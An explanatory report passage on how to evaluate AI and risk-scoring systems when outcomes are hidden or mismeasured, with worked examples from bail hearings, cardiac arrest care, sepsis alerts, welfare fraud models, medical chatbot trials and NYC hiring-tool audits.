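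Suppose the invented court assigned its cases at random to two judges. The lenient one released 400 of 500 defendants, with 70 rearrests. The strict one released 200 of 500, with 20 rearrests. The totals are the same as before. By the same arithmetic, the rearrest rate if everyone had been released would be between 14 and 34 percent based on the lenient judge's records, and between 4 and 64 percent based on the strict judge's. Sampling error aside, the two judges faced the same mix of people, so the same rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 14 to 34 percent. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) prove in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that limits of this sort are the best possible without further assumptions.

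Anyone who wants a single number must add an assumption, and reasonable assumptions can give different numbers. The strict judge released 40 percent of defendants, and 10 percent of those were rearrests. The lenient judge released 80 percent, with a rearrest rate of 17.5 percent. A straight line through these two points reaches about 21 percent for an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Alternatively, one can divide the difference in rearrests per defendant by the difference in release rates:

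(0.14 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.25.

This formula, which Chen and colleagues analyse in a more general form, in effect treats the defendants on whom the judges differ as typical of all defendants. The records are compatible with any figure from 14 to 34 percent, including 21 and 25. Chen and colleagues show that their formula is correct only under a condition on the unrecorded factors, which they consider often implausible. The condition holds, for example, if the file contains everything needed to predict the outcome. In a simulation with 10,459 real home loans and ten made-up loan officers, a learning method that used ranges was more accurate than one that used the single number, even when the condition held.

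Extrapolation has produced some reassuring results. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied it to 595,186 New York cases before 268 judges, who released 73 percent of defendants on average. They estimated that a prediction algorithm they built would recommend release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Using only released defendants lowered the estimate by just 1.2 points, so the hidden outcomes mattered little for this question. However, this comparison depends on the extrapolation being right, and researchers have to extrapolate further for courts that release fewer people.

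Some useful questions can be answered from recorded outcomes alone. Kleinberg and colleagues asked which of the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges a stricter judge should jail next. Because these defendants had all been released, their outcomes were recorded. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants and had 18.7 percent fewer failures to appear in court. By jailing in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction while jailing only 6.3 points more. The study's best-known figures are that an algorithm could cut failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 42 percent fewer people without more failures. These figures are less secure because they involve releasing people whom judges had detained, whose outcomes the researchers had to estimate from released defendants with similar files.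 They report that the gains remain broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what the files leave out.

Comparing judges also can't help with people whom no judge releases. For them the range stays at 0 to 100 percent unless an evaluator makes an assumption. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, show how to make that assumption explicit. The evaluator states how far the hidden rate may lie above or below the visible rate among people with the same recorded facts, and the method calculates the resulting range. The vendor's claim that detainees are at least as risky as released people with the same recorded facts corresponds to a gap of zero or more.

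They applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded factors, a credit score appeared to be more accurate for people on higher incomes than for those on lower incomes. They then calculated how large the hidden difference between funded and unfunded applicants would have to be for this disparity to vanish, which they call the breakdown level. Someone who knows the lending business still has to judge whether a difference of that size is likely, but this is a much more specific question than whether the score is fair.

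The same limit applies to *algorithmic frontiers*, curves that show the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives ranges when a judge sees unrecorded information, and exact values only under the two conditions set out above. Randomised trials can supply part of the missing evidence. But even with a trial of a bail risk score, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) could give only a range for how the score would perform without a judge.

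### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

A bail tool that nobody has used yet cannot have affected past outcomes, but once people act on a prediction, they can bring about the outcome it forecast. Suppose a hospital's model gives 100 comatose patients almost no chance of recovery, when 10 of them would in fact have woken. Doctors withdraw life support from all 100 because of the score. All 100 die, so the model appears to have been right every time in the hospital's records.

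Doctors' own forecasts can be self-fulfilling in the same way. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) examined 2,391 people who were unresponsive after doctors had restarted their hearts. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome, such as brain death. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, to which decisions to limit treatment may have contributed. The share who would have recovered with full treatment therefore lies between 26 percent, if none of the 1,431 would have recovered, and 86 percent, if all of them would have.

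To narrow this down, Elmer and colleagues had 38 specialists review the 1,431 cases in groups of three or four and separately estimate each patient's chances had treatment continued. In 518 cases, every reviewer put the chance below 1 percent. In 227, every reviewer put it at 1 percent or more, and in the other 686 the reviewers disagreed about whether it was below 1 percent. In 1,228 cases, no reviewer put the chance at 10 percent or higher, so the true share is probably much closer to 26 percent than to 86. But the reviewers knew that the patients had died, and they trained in the same profession whose pessimism the study was meant to examine. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of research on brain injury, mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow for organ donation. These cases show that hopeless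 forecasts can be wrong, but not how often they are.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these expert estimates to test prediction models on 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had hidden outcomes. A developer who counts all the hidden cases as failures to recover will largely train a model to recognise when doctors gave up. Leaving those cases out is not much better, because 68 percent of the remaining 1,068 patients recovered, a much better outlook than that of the patients doctors need advice about.

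The usual test, on patients with known outcomes, barely distinguished two of the study's neural networks, even though their predictions for patients with hidden outcomes differed greatly. One network learned only from patients with known outcomes, while the other also learned to match the experts' estimates. On patients with known outcomes, they scored 0.882 and 0.884 for AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random patient who did not. On patients with hidden outcomes, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

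The second network was less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. Its Brier score for these patients, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first network. A model that gave every patient a 50 percent chance would score 0.25. The second network came to agree with the experts partly by lowering almost everyone's predicted chances towards zero, including those of patients who recovered. Shen and colleagues present this as a trade-off that developers must choose openly, since no recorded outcome can show which network is right about the hidden patients.

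Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. If a school's early-warning system flags a student as likely to drop out and extra tutoring keeps that student enrolled, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Comparing a deployed system's predictions with later outcomes can therefore make harmful systems look accurate and useful ones look inaccurate, unless the evaluator accounts for how people acted on the predictions.

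### Records that measure something else

Even a complete set of outcomes may measure the wrong thing. A well-known case is a commercial system, widely identified as Optum's ImpactPro, that helped US health organisations choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in 2019 that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

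The usual test could not have exposed this, because the system was fairly good at predicting costs. If one person spends $10,000 a year on care and another, equally ill, spends $7,000 because they live far from a clinic, a model that predicts both figures perfectly will still rank the second person as less in need. The researchers found the problem because they had an unusual dataset, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the study. It included the system's predictions, the ingredients used to build the system and separate data on patients' outcomes. Outsiders who study such systems rarely have all three.

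Arrests are a similar stand-in for offending. Mukundan and colleagues point out that arrest records reflect surveillance, detection and recording as well as what people did. They distinguish three possible faults in a label: it may be inaccurate, accurately record something other than the intended quantity, or cover only part of the population. Predicting the labels more accurately does not fix the last two.

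The invented court has both of these faults. Its range of 9 to 49 percent is for rearrests. If every arrest there reflects a real offence and the police catch at least half of those who offend, then between 90 and 180 of the 600 released defendants offended, and the offending rate for all 1,000 lies between 9 and 58 percent. If nobody knows what share of offenders the police catch, the upper limit is 100 percent.

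When a model is trained on a poor stand-in for the outcome of interest, extra information can make it worse at predicting that outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges developers' common assumption that more data can only help. If 20 percent of residents offend in each of two districts, but the police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates will be 10 and 5 percent. A model that uses district will predict arrests better than one that doesn't, but it will give residents of the first district twice the risk score for the same behaviour.

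A stand-in outcome can be good enough for some purposes. Judges in New York were legally supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, and Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm to predict that. Following the algorithm's ranking also reduced every category of crime, including the most violent, because different kinds of misconduct tend to be correlated. This supports using one recorded outcome in place of another, but crime was also measured by arrests, so the result can't show how well any of these records track actual offending.

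### Asking whether the same action holds across the range

Evidence that supports only a range of values can still be enough for a decision. Mukundan and colleagues propose that regulators in this situation ask whether the proposed action "remains justified throughout that range". Uses that pass this test may go ahead, while uses that are justified in only part of the range need better evidence or a narrower scope. Institutions would record this reasoning in a document the paper calls a Validity Case.

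Suppose the invented court wants to use its tool to send flagged defendants a text message before each hearing. The message is cheap and harmless, so it's worth sending whether the tool's precision is 5 percent or 88 percent, and the court could start tomorrow without narrowing that range. Now suppose the court wants to detain people because the tool flagged them, and the law allows this only if at least 25 percent of them would otherwise be rearrested. With no assumptions, precision could be anywhere from 5 to 88 percent, so the court can't show that it meets the threshold, and the proposal fails. If the flagged people who were detained are at least as risky as those who were released, precision is at least 30 percent and the proposal passes.

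The regulator can then ask how wrong that assumption can be before the answer changes, which is the breakdown idea from the Australian loan study. Precision reaches 25 percent if 75 of the 300 flagged people would be rearrested. The released group includes 15 of them, so the other 60 must come from the 250 detainees. The case for detention therefore holds if at least 24 percent of flagged detainees would be rearrested, compared with 30 percent of the flagged people who were released. Vendors have an interest in choosing assumptions that help their product, so a regulator should see the range without the assumption and the breakdown value alongside the vendor's preferred figure.

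The rule has a weakness when every option is risky, because a regulator who applied it to each one, including current practice, might find that none passes. Releasing everyone the tool flags, for example, would be hard to defend if 88 percent of them went on to reoffend. Mukundan and colleagues answer that the comparison should be among options that are practicable in the setting, including existing practice and less intrusive alternatives. This helps to rule out bad options, but when two remain and each is better in part of the range, somebody still has to decide which one is the default and who must produce evidence against it.

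Sometimes one option keeps the others open. Continuing treatment leaves withdrawal available later, and some of the missing outcomes appear in the meantime. In the 686 cardiac arrest cases where reviewers disagreed about the 1 percent line, which doctors in earlier research had identified as clinically relevant, the evidence could not support withdrawal across the whole range of expert opinion. According to the review of brain-injury research, the Neurocritical Care Society, a professional body, recommends waiting at least 72 hours. Among Elmer and colleagues' patients, a quarter of those who woke took more than 91 hours, and a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological outlook came within 37 hours. Waiting also prolongs intensive treatment for many patients who will never wake, which is hard on them and their families.

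## Producing the missing evidence: trials, pilots, monitoring and data collection

Doctors who wait longer before withdrawing life support see outcomes that early withdrawal would have hidden. A court, welfare office or hospital that wants to use an AI system can similarly produce missing evidence by deliberately changing how it treats some people or what it records about them. The methods differ in cost and in the claims they support.

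| Method | What the institution varies | What it records | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of access | Who decides with the tool's help, by lot | Decisions and outcomes in both groups | Offering the tool changes outcomes here by a certain amount |
| Silent run | Nothing, because staff never see the scores | Scores and later outcomes | The scores predict recorded outcomes at this site |
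| Before-and-after pilot | Whether staff have the tool, by date | Outcomes in both periods | Outcomes changed when the tool arrived |
| Routine monitoring | Nothing | Outcomes that normal practice reveals | The tool's error rate among those people |
| Random checks | Whom to check, or whom to release, by lot | Outcomes that normal practice hides | The tool's error rate among everyone in the lottery |
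| Targeted collection | Whose records to add to | New data on people with few records | Performance for people the old data could not cover |

### What a randomised trial tests

In the simplest trial, researchers randomly choose which caseworkers or cases get the tool. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from having the tool. The trial therefore tests the whole policy of using the tool, not the model alone.

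The advising trial at Georgia State University tested a data-driven advising protocol called MAAPS. Liu and colleagues report that the 7-point rise in graduation rates was statistically significant, which supports the claim that the protocol helped more students graduate there. To learn how much of the gain came from the predictions, researchers would need another group of students who got the same attention from advisers without the data. A university does not need to know this to decide whether to adopt the whole protocol.

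The job-placement pilot that Liu and colleagues describe turned out very differently. Researchers randomised which caseworkers could use a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, based on the programme's estimated effect for that person. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. The pilot therefore provides good evidence about the effect of giving those caseworkers the tool, but almost none about the quality of its recommendations.

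A little arithmetic shows why. If the tool changes the decision in a share c of cases, and each change improves the outcome by τ on average, the difference between the two groups is

c × τ.

If good advice would raise a jobseeker's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, but caseworkers change their decision in only 5 percent of cases, the trial groups will differ by half a percentage point. The number of people needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so this trial would need about 400 times as many people as one in which every decision changed.

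*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in judicial decisions and concludes that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either requires cash bail or releases the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in randomly chosen hearings.

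In interim data on 1,891 hearings, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 percent of hearings where they had not seen it and 75.5 percent where they had. They required cash bail in about a quarter of hearings either way, although the PSA recommended it in more than a third. Seeing the PSA did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Random assignment makes it possible to measure this, even though requiring bail hides what a person would have done if released without it. Defendants split at random into two groups would, on average, behave the same way if released without bail, so the groups can be compared without observing that behavior for everyone. Suppose the invented court from earlier randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to judges who see a score and 1,000 to judges who don't. Without the score, judges release 600 defendants, and police rearrest 90 of them. With the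 score, judges also release 600, and police rearrest 75.

Let s be the number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows s, but apart from chance it is the same in both groups. The judges without the score released 510 of these people, so they detained the other s − 510 needlessly. Adding the 90 releases that ended in an arrest, their mistakes come to

90 + (s − 510) = s − 420.

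For the judges with the score, the sum is

75 + (s − 525) = s − 450.

The score prevented 30 mistakes, whatever s is. The court still doesn't know how many mistakes its judges make in total. Judges without the score could have made anywhere from 90 to 490. A court that considers a needless detention worse than a bad release can give it more weight, and s still cancels.

The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a defendant about a high score and the warning itself changes the defendant's behavior, s is no longer the same in both groups. The conclusions about using the PSA without a judge depend on the same assumption. Nobody in Dane County tried using the PSA alone, but by bounding the possible difference, Ben-Michael and colleagues could still show that it would make more mistakes than the judges about missed court dates and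 violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, where the researchers also obtained all the information judges had when they decided, including the written statements that justify an arrest. Collecting this data is another way to address the problem of selective labels, because researchers who have the judge's whole file can much more easily defend the assumption that unrecorded facts did not drive the decision.

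### Chatbots with real users and with simulated cases

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the medical experiment with 1,298 people mentioned earlier. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned British adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses.

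When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and picked the right response in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and picked the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group picked the right response about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

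In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model. This was well below the rate when the models were tested alone, and many users then left the condition out of their answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In an extreme case, two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

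Bean and colleagues also tried two tests without human participants, and a developer who relied on either would have missed this failure. In the first, the models answered medical exam questions about the same conditions, and their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In the second, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people, and they did well on different scenarios.

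The models in the experiment are old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and later models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 used some of these newer models and got much better results. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinicians who decide step by step what to ask a patient and which tests to order, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the expected diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22 percent for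 physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnosis in complex cases* (2026) notes that the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such hard cases.

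Microsoft's result is strong evidence that AI can outperform generalists working alone at diagnosing recorded cases. The comparable figure from the British experiment is the 94.9 percent that the models achieved on their own, because no patient had to describe symptoms to MAI-DxO and no one had to decide whether to follow its advice. The models in the two studies are also about two years apart, so comparing the results can't show whether a current model would still lose so much accuracy in conversation with the public. Answering that requires repeating the British experiment with current models.

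In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency department cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Real records are a harder and fairer test than case reports from a journal. But the hospital had already treated the patient in one of the cases Michigan Public describes, so the model's answer couldn't affect that treatment. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That would test whether the system can get the information it needs from real patients. Testing whether it makes patients healthier would require a further trial, in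 which some patients' doctors receive the system's advice and others don't.

### Pilots and checks after launch

Institutions often try a system on a small scale without a control group. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, so the developers reweighted its training data. When the city ran the model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women instead, and the city shelved it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported this in 2025. A pilot like this tests the model on current applicants rather than old case files, which is often enough to show that a correction worked only on the old files.

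US hospitals took the opposite course with the Epic sepsis model, released in 2018. Hundreds adopted it, and independent checks came later. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites (0.5 is chance). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely by place, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

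One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so part of the score repeated what the staff knew. The explanation comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested Epic's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Each system first tuned the second version on its own past patients. That version then triggered the alerts while the first ran silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients.

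The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but it still produced many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert level at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients developed sepsis. Following Epic's advice, they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and a hospital that looks only at the AUROC wouldn't know they had been left out.

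The comparison may slightly overstate the new version's performance. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ failure. An alert from the new version could prompt staff to order the culture and antibiotics, which would help create the case it had predicted. The old version ran silently, so it could not have this effect. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch, so the bias was probably small. A hospital could avoid this bias by running a new model silently before turning on the alerts. The study did not set out to measure, and does not show, whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

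According to Liu and colleagues, Wisconsin ran an early-warning system for school dropouts from 2012 to 2023 with little or no apparent effect, and nobody systematically collected data on how schools used its predictions. Schools may have ignored the warnings, or they may have acted on them with help that didn't work, and these two problems need opposite remedies. A short form recording what each school did for each flagged student would have made it much easier to tell which had happened.

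Comparing outcomes before and after a system's launch is cheaper still, but easy to misread. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 percent after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. They also warn that such tools often arrive alongside prosecutorial reforms, which makes it hard to tell what the tools contributed.

### What monitoring misses

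After launch, an institution usually monitors a system by comparing its predictions with what happened. The comparison can include only people whose outcomes the institution sees, so the problem of selective labels affects monitoring too. A lender's monthly count of defaults, for example, leaves out reliable applicants whom the model refused. The count can also improve while the service gets worse. If the lender raises its cut-off and turns away half its former customers, defaults will probably fall, however many of them would have repaid.

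Monitoring the inputs helps to a degree. If applicants are suddenly much younger than those in the training data, the lender has reason to worry before any loans default. But a change in the applicants doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate, and accuracy can also fall when the applicants haven't changed.

Retraining can make the problem worse. If a welfare office investigates only people with high risk scores and retrains the model on the results, it learns more each year about the kinds of people it already suspects and nothing about everyone else. A mistaken belief that one group is safe, or that another most needs watching, can therefore persist through any number of updates.

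Deliberate random checks fill this gap. Rotterdam investigated about 1,000 people a year. Suppose it had chosen 300 of them at random from all its recipients and the other 700 by score. From the random group, the city could have estimated each year how common wrong payments were, to within about 4.6 percentage points, and it would have had a fair sample on which to test any model. If random checks find a wrong payment 21 percent of the time and checks on people with high scores do so 32 percent of the time, the city would have found 33 fewer wrong payments a year than by using scores alone. The number of people investigated without a wrong payment being found would have risen from 680 to 713.

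Small groups need more checks. If 7 percent of recipients are under 27, the 300 random checks will include about 21 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be around 17 percentage points. The city could select young people at a higher rate and then give each of them less weight in the overall average. This reweighting is sound, unlike reweighting passive data, because the city sets each person's chance of selection.

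The invented court could likewise release some detainees at random to narrow its estimate of the rearrest rate if everyone went free, which now ranges from 9 to 49 percent. Suppose it releases 40 of its 400 detainees this way and police rearrest 12 of them. Allowing for chance, between about 16 and 44 percent of all the detainees would have been rearrested if released, so the overall rate lies between roughly 15 and 27 percent. This estimate requires no assumptions about why judges detain people.

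### Whose data to collect

Random checks suit a system that makes one prediction about each person. For tables that link people with films or jobs, Nickel proposes collecting new data with one of two aims. Both aims follow from the k-core condition described earlier, under which every person and item needs at least k links if the world has rank k.

His first aim is to raise k for the whole network, so that tests can remain valid for everyone even if tastes or abilities are more complicated. His second is to assume a fixed level of complexity and bring as many people as possible up to the number of links it requires. An evaluator can use the existing records to compute which new records would serve either aim.

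The two aims can favour different people. Suppose a platform has enough records for every item, and that 900 of its 1,000 users have at least 20 records each, 60 have 12 and 40 have 5. Under the first aim, the platform starts with the 40 users who have 5 records. Collecting 7 more for each of them, 280 in all, raises the permitted rank for the whole network from 5 to 12. Under the second aim, at rank 20, it starts with the 60 users who have 12 records, because they need only 8 more each, while the other 40 need 15. A budget of 480 records would bring all 60 up to the standard but leave nothing for the 40 users with the fewest records.

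Nickel presents the two aims as technical objectives, but choosing between them also decides who can expect reliable evidence about how a system treats them. Covering the most people per record is sensible for a film site, but a public employment service would struggle to defend it, because the people with the least data are often those who have been out of work longest.

Nickel doubts that any central body could collect enough data for the largest domains. He suggests participatory data curation, in which many people, including those the data is about, help to gather and maintain it. He says that research on fairness also supports participation, and that there are similar arguments for open science and open-source models. As an alternative, he mentions giving AI systems simpler tasks or a narrower scope.

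His argument for participation is about scale, and he doesn't work out how to organise it. Volunteers differ from everyone else, so an open invitation would produce another passively collected dataset with its own gaps. Participation is more promising when organisers can ask particular people for particular records, as a film site might ask a user to rate a film outside their usual taste. A jobseeker can't try fifteen jobs to supply missing data, but could do several short work samples, if someone first showed that the samples reflect performance in the job. Welfare recipients have good reason not to volunteer information to an office that might use it to cut their benefits, but they might give it to an independent body that has promised not to pass it on.

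### Where these methods run out

Few people would accept a court that jailed defendants at random. The Dane County trial avoided this by randomizing only what the judge got to read, and Ben-Michael and colleagues note that such a trial is possible even where the law requires a human to decide. Releasing detainees at random is easier to justify than detaining people at random, since nobody loses their liberty for the study, but it puts possible victims at risk without their consent. A court could limit randomization to defendants on whom its judges often disagree, but it would then learn nothing about those whom no judge releases.

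If a benefits programme has places for only half of the people who qualify, drawing lots is a reasonable way to choose among them and also creates a randomised trial. But if the law entitles everyone who qualifies to the benefit, a lottery withholds something that people are owed. People whose rent depends on a benefit decision are also much less free to refuse a trial than the volunteers in the British chatbot experiment, whose illnesses were invented.

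Trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a chatbot gives fatal advice once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 600 conversations has about a 6 percent chance of including an instance. When researchers see no harm in n cases, they can rule out only rates above about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 conversations without fatal advice, and someone would have to check what happened after each one.

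Some outcomes also take years to measure. Researchers at Georgia State had to wait six years to count graduates. They could have reported much sooner by using first-year credits, but credits are only a stand-in for graduation, because a student can earn them quickly and still drop out.

By the time results are published, the developer may have replaced the model. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and the first outside validation across several health systems also appeared in February 2026. A regulator shouldn't conclude from a bad result for GPT-4o that current models fail too, or assume that higher exam scores mean the problem is solved. But the experiment by Bean and colleagues identified a specific failure, in which people left out symptoms and then overlooked good suggestions, and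 a regulator can reasonably ask the developer of a new model to repeat the test.

An institution can also run the comparison permanently. If a court withholds the score in a randomly chosen tenth of its hearings, every new version of the system has a control group from its first day of use. This works well when outcomes are known within weeks, as with missed court dates. If the outcome is graduation, the system would be replaced several times before the first results came in.

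Finally, evidence from one place may not hold in another. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the new Epic model needed an alert level of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's level, it would have missed more cases than it intended, even with a model tuned to its own patients. A hospital can check accuracy itself by running the model silently for a few months, but whether alerts help patients also depends on how many nurses are on shift and what else competes for their attention, so a trial elsewhere gives only partial guidance. Liu and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions lack the data and staff to build their own systems and have to buy from vendors. These jurisdictions will often struggle to run trials too. A county with 200 bail hearings a year would need more than nine years to collect as many cases as Dane County's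 interim data contain, so it would have to pool cases with neighbouring counties or rely on evidence from elsewhere.

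## What an audit can establish without validation

A county too small to run its own trial can still ask someone other than the vendor to examine a system before buying it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. Independence here means only that the auditors work separately from the team that built the system. Some auditors have a contract with the organisation they examine, which usually chooses and pays them. Others, such as the journalists who investigated Rotterdam's model, have no contract. They can choose their own questions but often struggle to get the information they need.

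To know what an audit establishes, a reader has to ask which claim the auditors examined, what access they had, which tests they ran, how they worded the verdict and who will rely on it. An audit can mislead people when these don't match, as when auditors test a narrow claim and an employer relies on the verdict for a broad one.

### Four kinds of check

Auditors can check an organisation's process, a system's outputs, differences between groups, or whether the system achieves its purpose. Each check can leave many questions unanswered, as Rotterdam's welfare model illustrates.

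| Check | What auditors need | What they could learn in Rotterdam | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Records and interviews | The city never ran its own script for checking whom the model flagged | Whether the model flagged the right people |
| Outputs | A way to run the system | The model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people when their Dutch was listed as poor | Whether those people received more wrong payments |
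| Group differences | Everyone's score and group | Whether the model flagged women more often than men | Whether it made more mistakes about women |
| Purpose | Outcomes for a fair sample of people | How many more wrong payments the model found than random selection | Whether the gain justified the harm of the investigations |

Only the check of purpose tests whether the system works, and it needs outcome data that the organisation may not have. Auditors can do the other checks without this data, which makes them cheaper and possible even when the system cannot be validated. These checks can expose serious faults, but a system that does well on them may still be useless.

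### How a random score passes a bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a check of group differences. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain what the auditor must calculate. For a tool that selects applicants, it is the share selected in each race and sex category. For a tool that scores them, it is the share in each category who score above the median. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is

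0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can officially pass or fail.

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that gives each applicant a random score. Every applicant has a 50 percent chance of scoring above the median, so the expected rate is the same for every race and sex. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the chance that either ratio falls below 0.8 is less than one in a million. The tool would get excellent audit results even though its scores are unrelated to who can do the job.

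A small group's selection-rate ratio can be low by chance. If the group has only 20 applicants and the comparison group's selection rate is 50 percent, a random score will put the ratio below 0.8 about 13 percent of the time. An accurate tool can also produce a low ratio if a smaller share of one group's applicants hold a licence the job requires.

Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group are qualified. A tool that selects all 50 qualified men but picks 50 women at random has an impact ratio of 1, even though it rejects about half of the qualified women. An auditor would need to know who was qualified to see this, and the law doesn't require anyone to find out.

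Employers with too little data of their own may rely on "test data", which Gerchick and colleagues found in 16 percent of the 44 audit reports they collected. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and some test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such an audit provides no evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

### Missing people and pooled jobs

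Audits based on real applicants have other gaps. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits, where each audit covers one tool and position, and found that 83 percent lacked race or sex information for some applicants. They used a form of partial identification to see how much this could matter. Suppose a group has a known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x more people did not state their group. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate lies between

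s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

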